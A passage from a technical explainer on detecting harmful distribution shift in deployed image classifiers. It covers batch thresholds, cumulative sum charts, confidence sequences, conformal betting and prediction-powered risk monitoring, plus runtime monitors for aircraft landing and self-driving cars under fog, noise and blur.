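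### One batch a minute

For a given batch size, lowering the false alarm rate also lowers the detection rate, and this tradeoff is severe when checks are frequent. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate on source data, a drop of up to five points is acceptable, and the monitor checks one batch of 500 images every minute. Suppose also that the monitor's estimate of accuracy has the same sampling noise as a direct count of correct answers. ATC has this noise on source images because it counts the scores above a cut-off that 80% of them exceed.

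The standard deviation of the estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.79 percentage points. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations below 80%, which is about 77.1%. The monitor would detect a fall to 75% in 86% of batches. But at 1,440 batches a day, it would also raise 72 false alarms daily.

An operator might accept one false alarm a month, or one in 43,200 batches. The threshold is then 72.7%, which is 4.07 standard deviations below 80%. The alarm is meant to detect a fall to 75%, but because the threshold is lower than that, such a fall would set it off in only 12% of batches.

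Larger batches are the way out. With 2,000 images every four minutes, the standard deviation halves and there are only 10,800 checks a month.

| Batch | False alarms allowed | Threshold | Detection of a fall to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images, every minute | 72 a day | 77.1% | 86% |
| 500 images, every minute | 1 a month | 72.7% | 12% |
| 2,000 images, every 4 minutes | 1 a month | 76.7% | 96% |
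| 2,000 images, every 4 minutes, estimate 2 points high | 1 a month | 76.7% | 36% |

With one false alarm a month, the larger batches also detect the fall sooner. They take about 4.2 minutes, while the small batches need an average of 8.4 tries, or 8.4 minutes.

The last row shows how much a small bias lowers the detection rate. If the estimate is two points too high in fog, a true accuracy of 75% is estimated at 77%, which is above the threshold. Errors of this size are common, since ATC's average error on ImageNet-C was 2.5 points even in its best version. Restoring the detection rate to about 96% would require batches of 5,000, one every ten minutes.

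A harmless shift also causes false alarms. If light haze lowers accuracy to 78%, the 2,000-image monitor raises an alarm on 7% of batches, or about 26 times a day. The limit of one false alarm a month applies only while the images match the source data.

These numbers assume that source accuracy is known exactly, that images and batches are independent, and that the estimates follow a normal distribution. The normal approximation is least accurate far from the average, and an exact binomial calculation for the 72.7% threshold gives 1.8 false alarms a month instead of one. Dependence between images has a much larger effect. If 500 consecutive video frames carry only as much information as 50 independent images, the false alarm rate at the 77.1% threshold is about 30%, not 5%. A conformal threshold avoids the normal approximation, but limiting false alarms to one in 43,200 batches would require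 at least 43,199 source batches, or 21.6 million images.

### Thresholds in new conditions

A threshold that works on source images can fail badly on other images. Yun and colleagues set their detector's threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on clean CIFAR-10 images, then applied it to images that had been altered, but not by an attack. They also set a new threshold for each type of alteration, using separate images altered in the same way.

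| Change | Flagged with the clean threshold | Flagged with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |
| Severe Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Mild brightness change | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Mild contrast change | 4.7% | 4.5% |

The new thresholds brought all five rates to between 4.50% and 5.36%. Nobody attacked these images, so they count as harmless for an adversarial detector. But severe pixelation may still lower the classifier's accuracy, in which case an accuracy monitor would be right to raise an alarm. A separate test avoids this problem by keeping only images whose predicted class stayed the same after random noise was added. Weak noise left the rate near 5%, but strong noise raised it to 17.51%.

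Setting the threshold on a single harmless change can be just as misleading. In a related analysis across 12 combinations of image set and network, a threshold set only on noisy images flagged 65.60% of cropped ones. Setting it on crops, flips and noise together brought the false alarm rate for each to between 4.26% and 5.61%. But this pooled threshold detected 88.41% of attacks, compared with 96.12% for the threshold set on crops alone.

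Conformal guarantees weaken for the same reason. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, measured this on ImageNet-C with prediction sets, where the classifier returns every class whose probability is above a cut-off instead of a single answer. They chose the cut-off on clean images so that the set would contain the right class 90% of the time.

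| Images | Sets containing the right class | Average set size | Size needed for about 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 78.7% | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 58.7% | 3.3 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 29.8% | 3.3 | 338.6 |
| iWildCam, new wildlife cameras | 79.6% | 24.4 | 51.6 |

The sets barely grew as the corruption got worse, so their size was almost useless as a warning. Correia and Louizos partly restored the guarantee by reweighting the calibration images to match 300 unlabelled images from the new conditions. At severity 5, their better version raised the share of sets containing the correct class from 29.8% to 84.0%, but the sets averaged 266 classes. They warn that reweighting can make matters worse when there is little or no shift.

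A quantile alarm relies on the same exchangeability assumption. When fog harms the model's accuracy, we want this assumption to fail, because its failure sets off the alarm. But the assumption also fails in harmless haze, where the false alarm rate could then be anything.

### A procedure

1. **Split the data by source photograph.** Use separate images to fit the signal, set the threshold and test the result. Yun and colleagues used 40,000 images to fit their detector, 5,000 to put its scores on a common scale, 5,000 to set the threshold and 5,000 to test it. The measured false alarm rate was 5.58%, with a 95% interval from 4.98% to 6.25%.

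2. **Hold out whole corruption types.** Keep them out of both fitting and threshold setting, because a random split can hide failures like the one that Becker and colleagues found with glass blur.

3. **Fix the tolerance, the costs and the expected mix of conditions before looking at the test results.** Then choose the threshold, using batches of the same size as in deployment.

4. **Measure both error rates, with intervals.** Give the detection rate for each held-out type and the false alarm rate for each harmless condition. Detecting 96 of 100 independent harmful batches gives a 95% interval from about 90% to 98%. With no false alarms in 100 clean batches, the true rate could still be 3%. Demonstrating at most one false alarm a month takes about three months of clean operation without any. These intervals don't cover new corruption types, because 100 batches of snow are still only one type.

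5. **Decide in advance when to reset the threshold.** A new classifier, camera, image-processing step or location is a good reason. A run of alarms is a reason to label some images first. If 320 of 400 randomly chosen images are classified correctly, accuracy is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 76% to 84%. That supports a reset when the limit is 75%. With 200 images the interval would reach down to 74.5%, so the shift could still be harmful. The same labels provide the correction to the suitability filter's margin.

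Resetting automatically on all recent data is dangerous, because the threshold adapts to the failures it should detect. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* compared two update rules for its robot monitor. With updates only after successful episodes, the monitor flagged 94.1% of failing episodes and had a false alarm rate of 8.2%. Updating after every episode cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, but the monitor then flagged only 29.4% of failing episodes. A robot can often detect afterwards whether it completed its task, but checking an image classifier's predictions requires labels, so each reset needs a fresh labelled sample. Error limits that hold however long the monitor runs require the sequential methods in the next section.

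## Monitoring a continuous stream of images

The daily 5% test described earlier has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. If the batches are independent, this chance keeps rising as the monitor tests more of them.

| Batches tested | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 90 | 99% |
| 180 | 99.99% |

At one batch a minute, a false alarm is almost certain within three hours, and a stricter test only delays it. More generally, Farran (2026) states in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs on an endless stream.

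Overlapping batches slow the build-up of false alarms but don't prevent it. *Who Drifted* (2026) repeated a test at the 5% level on a rolling window after every new observation, using data from language-model evaluation. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. Some of its apparent successes were also false alarms, because they came before the change.

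One remedy is to make each test stricter than the last. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider giving the i-th test a significance level of 6δ/(π²i²), because these levels add up to δ over an endless series of tests. With δ = 0.05, the first test has a level of 3% and the thousandth 0.000003%. This controls false alarms but ignores the overlap between successive tests, so it detects fewer failures than a method designed for streams.

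### The cumulative sum chart

A small rise in error may be invisible in any one batch but clear over ten. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and adds up such evidence. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, describe the standard version:

1. Measure the signal's normal average, μ₀, on source data.
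2. Choose μ₁, the smallest raised average that the chart should detect quickly, and set the allowance K = (μ₁ − μ₀)/2.
3. Start a running total U at zero. For each new value X, update it to U = max(0, U + X − μ₀ − K).
4. Raise an alarm when U exceeds a limit H.

Suppose the signal is a label-free estimate of the error rate, such as ATC's, on batches of 100 images. The estimate normally averages 20%, the chart should detect a rise to 24%, and H is 20 points. K is then 2 points, so each batch adds its estimate minus 22 to the chart's running sum. Fog arrives at batch 4.

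| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated error (%) | 21 | 25 | 20 | 27 | 24 | 29 | 23 | 28 |
| Change in total | −1 | +3 | −2 | +5 | +2 | +7 | +1 | +6 |
| Total U | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 15 | 16 | 22 |

The chart raises an alarm at the fifth foggy batch. Without the reset to zero, a long clear spell would build up a large negative total, which the foggy batches would have to cancel before the chart could raise an alarm.

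Developers choose H based on the average run length, which is the average number of batches before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The next table uses a standard approximation and assumes independent, normally distributed estimates with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Limit H (points) | Average run length | Average delay, error rises to 24% | Average delay, error rises to 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
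| 12 | 119 batches | 6.4 batches | 2.6 batches |
| 16 | 338 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 938 | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| 32 | 19,100 | 16.3 | 5.9 |

Raising H from 12 to 32 makes false alarms 160 times rarer and the delay about 2.5 times longer. This is a much better trade-off than a batch-by-batch test offers. Such a test with the same run length of 938 batches would need a threshold of 32.3% and would take 52 batches on average to detect a rise to 24%.

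The chart is sensitive to small biases in the signal for the same reason. If harmless haze raises the estimate by one point, the average run length at H = 20 falls from 938 batches to about 140.

Some false alarms can also come much earlier than the average run length. With a false alarm probability of 1 in 200 at each step, the average is 200 steps, but a tenth of false alarms come within the first 21. In simulations by Franck and colleagues with this setting, average run lengths were 205 to 234 steps while the model's probabilities were well calibrated and 14 to 43 steps after they became miscalibrated.

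Another test of the chart used CIFAR-10, with a network trained to tell vehicles from animals but never shown planes or birds. The chart raised no alarm during 8,000 familiar images and raised one after 47 images of planes and birds. It compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes, so it needs a label for every image.

Drift detection software often includes the same chart under the name Page–Hinkley test. Franck and colleagues note that such software usually estimates μ₀ from all the data so far instead of from a fixed reference set. Slowly thickening fog would then raise μ₀ too, which hides part of the change. A fixed reference doesn't guarantee detection either. In *Who Drifted*, a properly calibrated Page–Hinkley test kept to its false alarm rate but missed a subtle real change.

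### Bounds that hold at every moment

A cumulative sum chart makes false alarms rare but still raises one eventually. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead limit the probability of ever raising one. An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all valid together. If R̄ₜ is the running risk after t images, the lower bounds Lₜ satisfy

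P(R̄ₜ ≥ Lₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ(new)

The operator can therefore check after every image and stop at any time. The monitor also needs an upper bound U on the source risk, which fails with probability at most δ(source). It raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + ε

where ε is the tolerance. A false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to fail, so its probability over the whole life of the monitor is at most δ(new) + δ(source).

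Suppose a classifier gets 20% of 10,000 labelled source images wrong, and δ(source) is 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1, gives a margin of

√[ln(1/δ) / (2n)] = √[ln(20) / 20,000] = 0.012

or 1.2 points. U is therefore 21.2%, and with a tolerance of 5 points the alarm line is 26.2%. With only 1,000 source images, the margin would be 3.9 points and the line 28.9%.

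The delay depends mostly on how far the risk rises above the line. A simple confidence sequence combines Hoeffding's inequality with the shrinking significance levels described above. With δ(new) = 0.05, its margin is 9.3 points after 1,000 images and 3.3 points after 10,000. If the shift is present from the start and the observed error equals the true risk, the alarm comes after:

| True risk | Images before the alarm |
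|---|---|
| 50% | 115 |
| 40% | 410 |
| 35% | 1,100 |
| 30% | 7,500 |
| 26% | No alarm |

A risk of 26% exceeds the tolerance but is below the alarm line because of the source margin. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds the same pattern for a related method, whose expected delay is shorter when the loss rises more.

Tighter bounds shorten these delays. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that narrow when the losses vary little. Some of the tightest require the risk to stay constant after deployment, a condition that fails when fog gradually thickens. For drifting risk, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a conjugate-mixture empirical Bernstein bound, which requires only independent images and a bounded loss.

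They tested the rule on CIFAR-10-C with three levels of fog and a classifier that returns a set of possible classes. The loss was 1 when the set missed the correct class, and the tolerance was 5 points. Only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. On corrupted handwritten digits, the most harmful change was a shift in the digit's position, which people would barely notice.

Controlling false alarms can slow detection. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) compares a monitor that uses the observed running risk without a margin against one with a guarantee on false alarms. When both checked after every observation, the average delay was 166 for the monitor without a margin and 262 for the one with the guarantee, and only the monitor without a margin raised false alarms. With batches of 50, both average delays fell to 75, although delays varied widely between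 runs.

Late labels can delay an alarm far more. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a monitor that uses labels to track a mental-health model over 20 time steps. With immediate labels, the monitor raised an alarm soon after performance began to fall. When labels took a month (18 steps) to arrive, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

### Replacing labels with a proxy for error

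Amoukou and colleagues use a second model to predict the deployed model's errors, and flag every image whose predicted error is above a cut-off. They use labelled source images to choose a cut-off that catches many of the errors while keeping false alarms, meaning images the deployed model got right, below a set share of the flagged images, such as 20%.

Some flagged answers are right, so the monitor subtracts the share of these on the source data:

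running risk ≥ share flagged in the stream − share flagged but right on source data

A confidence sequence for the right-hand side replaces the labelled lower bound. This relies on the paper's assumption that the share of images that are flagged but predicted correctly doesn't grow in the stream.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, relax this assumption. The monitor also misses some errors, and these can offset the wrongly flagged images. Their version requires only that

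flagged but right (stream) ≤ flagged but right (source) + wrong but not flagged (stream)

Suppose the monitor flags a correct prediction on 4% of source images. In fog, it flags 40% of images and misses errors on another 6%. The estimated lower limit on the risk is then 40% − 4% = 36%, before any margin for sampling error. The alarm should sound when the true risk exceeds 25%.

| Flagged but right in fog | True risk | Amoukou's assumption | Schirmer's assumption | Is 36% a valid lower limit? |
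|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 43% | Holds | Holds | Yes |
| 9% | 37% | Fails | Holds | Yes |
| 22% | 24% | Fails | Fails | No, and the alarm is false |

The monitor flags 40% of the images in all three cases, so an operator needs labels to tell them apart.

The error predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on photographs of faces, with a classifier that did poorly on blond men, and increased the share of blond men in the stream. The predictor explained only 35% of the variation in error on source images, but the lower bound stayed close to the one computed with true errors. Averaging the predicted errors without a cut-off led to a much later alarm.

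Results on US census data were weaker. The method detected 48% of harmful changes between states and years, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. None of these tests involved weather, noise or blur.

### When the model adapts itself

Schirmer and colleagues use one minus the deployed model's highest class probability as the proxy, so they need no second model. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated, but they must be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Confident errors in fog, like those of InternVL3.5-2B, would therefore weaken the alarm.

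The method is for test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps updating its parameters on unlabelled incoming images. TENT, for example, adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident. This can restore some accuracy on noisy images, but confidence rises whether or not the predictions improve. A confidence cut-off set before deployment would then flag fewer and fewer errors.

The monitor therefore resets the cut-off after each update. It runs the updated model on the same 1,000 labelled source images and chooses the cut-off that gives the best F1 score for identifying errors. The running risk is an average over the whole series of updated models, and the alarm line still comes from the original model.

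In the main experiment, Gaussian noise on ImageNet images increased gradually to severity 5. TENT made the risk cross the threshold later, and the label-free bound stayed close to the labelled one. The monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for all four adaptation methods when the stream started at severity 5, and it raised no alarms on clean ImageNet images.

Adaptation can also cause the failure. With a very high learning rate, TENT made the model assign every image to the same class, even though the noise was only severity 1. The monitor detected this soon after.

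For a model that doesn't adapt, the relaxed assumption failed throughout the stream at severity 5. The cut-off stays fixed for such a model, and Schirmer and colleagues leave a better way of setting it to future work. An ordinary roadside classifier doesn't adapt, so its operator can't rely on the false alarm guarantee. The proxy also worked poorly for methods that adapt only the last layer. With these methods, the alarm failed under severe noise until Schirmer and colleagues replaced confidence with the distance between an image's features and the nearest class.

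### Betting against the source conditions

Another way to accumulate evidence is to place imaginary bets that the data have changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts with a stake of 1 and computes a conformal p-value for each new image from a score such as one minus the probability of the correct class. A bet on small p-values multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average factor is 1 and the stake isn't expected to grow.

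The probability that the stake ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. Raising an alarm when the stake reaches 100 therefore carries at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Fourteen images in a row, each with a p-value of 0.10, would raise the stake to 1.4¹⁴, or about 111.

The ordinary form of this process, called a conformal martingale, also responds to harmless changes, such as a larger share of dim images. *WATCH* reduces this response by weighting the source images to match the new mix. The weights come from a classifier trained to separate source images from new ones. Suppose 10% of source images are dim, and all of these but no others have scores of 0.6 or more. Without weights, a new dim image with a score of 0.6 gets a p-value of about 0.10 and multiplies the stake by 1.4. If half of the new images are dim, weighting raises the p-value to about 0.50 and the stake doesn't change.

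On CIFAR-10-C, the unweighted version quickly raised an alarm when fewer than half of the images had slight brightness corruption. The weighted version raised no alarm in that case or at severity 3 with 60% of images corrupted, but it did raise one at severity 5 with 70% corrupted. These results are averages of only five runs. An alarm means that reweighting no longer explains the scores, not necessarily that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance.

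*WATCH* also needs labels, because its main score depends on the correct class. Only a secondary monitor, which triggers the reweighting, works from images alone. On three tabular datasets where the relation between inputs and labels changed, the weighted version raised an alarm after 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method.

Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory behind the guarantee. Their original theorem omitted a condition called bag sufficiency, which allows a new observation to depend on which earlier observations occurred but not on their order. Consecutive video frames break this condition because each resembles the one just before it.

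### A few labels and many unlabelled images

If an operator can label a small share of the stream, the unlabelled images can make those labels go further. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, combines the two in a method called PPRM. A second model supplies a synthetic label ỹ for every image. At each step, with n labelled images x and N unlabelled images x̃, the estimated risk is

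R̂ = (η/N) Σ ℓ(f(x̃), ỹ) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x), y) − (η/n) Σ ℓ(f(x), ỹ)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, the first term is η times the rate at which the two models disagree on unlabelled images. The second is the deployed model's true error rate on the labelled images, and the third is η times the disagreement rate on those images. The weight η determines how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels.

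Suppose over 100 steps the models disagree on 30% of 1,500 unlabelled images. On 100 labelled images, they disagree on 28 and the deployed model is wrong on 34. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 30 + 34 − 28 = 36%. This is two points above the 34% measured on the labelled images, because the models disagree slightly less often on those images than on the stream.

The correction works even if the second model is poor. Its average disagreement with the deployed model is the same on labelled and unlabelled images, so the first and third terms cancel on average and only the true risk remains. This holds only if the labelled images are a random sample of the current stream, so an operator who labels only the clearest frames would underestimate the risk.

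A good second model makes the estimate less variable. The best weight is

η = Cov(true loss, synthetic loss) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(synthetic loss)]

Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 34% of images, the two models disagree on 30%, and both happen on 25%. The covariance is 0.25 − 0.34 × 0.30 = 0.148 and the variance of the synthetic loss is 0.21. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, η is 0.66, and the variance of the estimate falls from 0.224 to 0.127. PPRM calculates η from the previous 60 steps only, because using the current labels could bias the estimate.

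PPRM uses the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas, but with prediction-powered estimates in both bounds. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ(source) + δ(new), with no assumption about the quality of the second model or the type of shift. However, individual estimates can range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, which widens the bounds. PPRM is faster than using labels alone only if the fall in variance narrows the bounds by more than the larger range widens them.

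In the main vision experiment, a ResNet-32 classified CIFAR-10-C images while Gaussian noise rose gradually from none to severity 2. A much larger ResNet supplied the synthetic labels. Each step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and the total δ was 0.25. The true running risk crossed the threshold at step 600.

| Monitor | Alarm | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| PPRM | About step 760 | 160 steps |
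| Labelled images only | About step 800 | 200 steps |
| Unlabelled images only (Schirmer's method) | None in the period | – |

PPRM shortened the delay by a fifth, but its alarm still came 2,560 images after the risk had crossed the threshold, and it used 760 labels in all. The unlabelled monitor raised no alarm, which suggests that the method has trouble detecting moderate losses of accuracy, the ones an operator is also most likely to overlook. This is consistent with its fast alarms on ImageNet, where the noise was at severity 5.

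The deployed model can also supply the synthetic labels. The simple loss would then be useless, because the model's predictions would always match those labels. With a squared loss on the model's probabilities, PPRM raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for real labels alone.

A δ of 0.25 allows up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the monitor's life, which many operators would find too high. In the paper's simplified analysis, the delay is proportional to ln(1/δ(new)) when everything else stays fixed, so cutting δ(new) from the experiment's 0.20 to 0.01 would nearly triple the delay.

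### Short fog banks and video frames

A running average can hide a serious but short failure. Suppose a camera has processed 100,000 clear images with a risk of 20% when a fog bank raises the risk to 60% for 2,000 images. The running risk rises only to 20.8%. If the limit is 25%, the fog would have to last for almost 14,300 images before even a perfect monitor raised an alarm. This delay grows with the number of clear images before the fog.

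To limit the influence of past data, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will come eventually, although the average run length is at least 1/δ. To allow one false alarm a month with a check every minute, δ has to be about 0.00002 for each test. Running so many tests also takes more computation, so a cumulative sum chart or a sliding window may be more practical on a small device. For a road camera, where 20 minutes of fog can matter, one of these three methods should run alongside the running-risk monitor.

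Neighbouring video frames are similar, which undermines these guarantees as well as those of batch tests. At 30 frames a second, a minute of video has 1,800 frames. If the errors on consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further frame, those frames provide about as much information about the error rate as 95 independent images. If the true error rate is 20%, the standard deviation of the observed rate is then 4.1 percentage points instead of 0.9. A bound that treats all the frames as independent would be far too narrow.

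Using one frame a second would reduce the correlation to about 0.04 in this example. Alternatively, the monitor can average the loss over each short clip and treat that average, which still lies between 0 and 1, as one observation. Developers need to measure how long the dependence lasts in their own footage, because stationary traffic can keep the scene almost unchanged for minutes.

### Labelling a small sample after an alarm

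An operator who labels a random sample to check an alarm should draw the sample from images that arrived after the alarm, because those that triggered it may look worse than usual by chance.

If the limit is 25% and the model gets 20 of 50 new images wrong, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its error rate is about 28%, which confirms the failure. If it gets 13 wrong, the estimated error rate of 26% is too close to the limit to confirm or rule out a failure, so the operator needs more labels. Checking the result after every label creates the same repeated-testing problem as in the monitoring itself, and a confidence sequence can solve it.

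Labels can confirm that the model is failing, but they don't show why. Franck and colleagues suggest checking whether anyone has updated the model, whether the weather, season or time of day differs from the training data, and whether new kinds of object have appeared. They consider this better than simply recalibrating on recent data. If the fog clears while people are still labelling, the sample should also include stored images from the foggy period, since later images would show only that the model has recovered.

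## Monitoring single frames in aircraft and cars

When a car drives into fog at motorway speed, there is no time to label a sample and often too little to fill a batch. Its monitor has to check frames as they arrive, one at a time or a handful at most, and give a warning early enough for the driver or the vehicle to act.

### Warning time

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when fog blinds its camera, 150 metres before a stopped lorry. With a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs 30²/(2 × 7) = 64 metres to stop. The driver therefore has to start braking within the first 86 metres, which take 2.9 seconds. In general, an alarm that comes t seconds after the camera fails leaves the driver

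(d − v²/2a) / v − t

seconds to notice the warning, understand it and brake. Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the deceleration. The table assumes ten frames a second.

| Frames needed for an alarm | Time left at 30 m/s | Time left at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 s | 5.6 s |
| 20 | 0.9 s | 4.1 s |
| 50 | None: the car reaches the lorry | 1.1 s |

A batch of 50, which the tests described earlier treat as small, is useless at the higher speed. The table also shows that a car gains several seconds by slowing down early, on weak evidence. If the alarm is false, slowing down usually does less harm than an emergency stop would.

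An ordinary detection rate counts late warnings as successes. Suppose a car encounters ten dangerous fog banks and its monitor misses one. The alarms for the other nine give the driver 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.2 seconds to react. The detection rate is 90%, but if drivers need four seconds, only five of the nine warnings are useful.

At ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means 36 false alarms an hour. Raising an alarm only after five suspicious frames in a row would remove nearly all of them if the frames were independent, but neighbouring frames look alike, so a harmless shadow under a bridge can set off all five.

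### Three checks during a landing

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested frame monitors on an aircraft's approach to a runway. The approach runs from 3 nautical miles out to about 150 metres, which an airliner flying at 140 knots covers in about 75 seconds. A small object detector, YOLOv5-n, has to find the runway in each image. They compared three monitors:

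- The position check tests whether the aircraft is within the declared operating conditions. It compares readings of position and attitude with fixed limits, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. It doesn't use the image at all.
- The appearance check looks for unfamiliar images. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
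- The feature check looks for likely model errors. It stores the ranges of the detector's last-layer values for correct detections in the training images, and rejects detections whose values fall outside them.

The first two run before the detector, and the feature check runs after it. An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway, draws its box too inaccurately or reports a runway that isn't there. The detector made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 uncorrupted test images, which were simulated from 79 runways it had not seen.

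Dario and colleagues report each outcome as a share of all images. The table converts these figures into the share of errors each monitor rejected, the share of correct results it rejected, and the error rate among the images it let through.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct results rejected | Error rate of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
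| Appearance | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Position and appearance | 37% | 34% | 19.5% |
| Position and feature | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| Appearance and feature | 35% | 25% | 18.0% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Combining the three monitors cut the share of missed errors from about 80% to 52%, but raised the false alarm rate to 39%. Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other, because the combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. However, together they rejected 41% of the images (last column), and rejecting that many at random would have removed 41% of the errors, not much less than the 48% they caught. Only the feature check was clearly better than chance on its own.

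An operator may also want the position check because nobody approved the detector for use outside the declared conditions. The operator may want to reject an image taken outside those conditions even if the detector is right. Used this way, the check enforces a rule and gives little information about whether the runway box is correct.

The appearance check rejected 19% of these images, although none were corrupted. With the 1% cut-off that Dario and colleagues give as an example, applied at each end of four properties, the check would reject at most 8% of images like those in training. The additional rejections probably come from the new runways and from test images taken outside the permitted approach, since the researchers had removed images of that kind from the training data.

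### The same checks in fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues then applied five corruptions from ImageNet-C to the test images, at three severities. They left out the position check because corrupting an image doesn't change the aircraft's position. The declared conditions exclude fog and rain, but the simulated images come with no weather data that a monitor could check. In each of the last two columns, the first number is the share of errors rejected and the second is the share of correct results rejected.

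| Corruption and severity | Detector's error rate | Appearance check | Feature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 1 | 28.1% | 85% / 80% | 23% / 12% |
| Brightness, 3 | 60.5% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
| Defocus blur, 1 | 24.6% | 30% / 35% | 22% / 11% |
| Defocus blur, 3 | 61.6% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 40% |
| Fog, 1 | 24.2% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Fog, 3 | 29.3% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Frosted-glass blur, 1 | 27.2% | 19% / 20% | 18% / 13% |
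| Frosted-glass blur, 3 | 40.7% | 70% / 73% | 20% / 18% |
| Gaussian noise, 1 | 31.9% | 100% / 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Gaussian noise, 3 | 81.6% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The appearance check mostly detects the corruption itself. In nearly every row, it rejected correct results about as often as errors, so it can't identify the frames on which the detector fails. Detecting corruption is useful when the whole condition is harmful, as with severe noise. Fog raised the error rate by only 4, 6 and 9 points at the three severities, which is harmless under a tolerance of ten points, but the check still rejected 40%, 79% and 95% of the images.

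The check also missed the harm from frosted-glass blur at severity 2. The blur raised the error rate by 18 points, to 38.6%, but the check rejected 19% of the images, the same share as with no corruption, presumably because the four properties stayed within their normal ranges.

The feature check and the detector both did worst under severe noise, where the check rejected 46% of the correct results and only 6% of the errors. One likely reason is that the check examines the boxes the detector reports. If noise hides the runway completely, the detector reports no box, and the check has nothing to reject. A monitor that predicts recall from the whole image, like the one Becker and colleagues trained on corrupted photographs, doesn't depend on a reported box.

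Using both checks barely changed this pattern. In the mildest fog, together they rejected 48% of the errors and 46% of the correct results. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because such conditions are rare. But that reasoning doesn't apply to the false alarms on uncorrupted images, and they conclude that the monitors still reject too many usable images to be deployed in safety-critical systems.

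The study treats every image separately, so it doesn't measure warning time. A run of wrongly rejected frames might do little harm early in the approach, but 150 metres from the runway it could leave the crew without guidance when they have only seconds to respond.

### Predicting failure from a reconstructed image

SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues introduced in 2020, brought another single-frame signal to self-driving cars. An autoencoder learns to compress frames from ordinary driving and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar frames badly, so the monitor treats a large difference between a frame and its reconstruction as a sign that the car may soon misbehave:

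reconstruction error = average of (x − x̂)²

Here x is a pixel's value in the frame and x̂ is its value in the reconstruction. The monitor needs neither labels nor access to the driving model, and its threshold can come from the reconstruction errors on ordinary frames. Like the novelty scores described earlier, it measures how unusual a frame is, so Dario and colleagues group such methods with the checks for unfamiliar images.

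Fog may lower the reconstruction error, making a foggy frame seem more normal than a clear one. Suppose an autoencoder loses a fixed share of the fine detail, giving a squared error of 0.010 on clear frames. If fog leaves 40% of the contrast and the autoencoder still loses the same share of the detail, the error falls to 0.4² × 0.010 = 0.0016. The autoencoder may also reconstruct the unfamiliar grey background poorly, which would raise the error. Developers can measure which effect is larger on their own corruption set, and raise an alarm on unusually low errors as well as high ones.

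### When a driving model changes its explanation

Some newer driving models explain their decisions in words, which gives a monitor another output to check. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested one such model, the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 driving scenes, first with clean images and then with noise, fog or changed brightness. From camera images and the car's recent motion, the model produces a short explanation and a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds.

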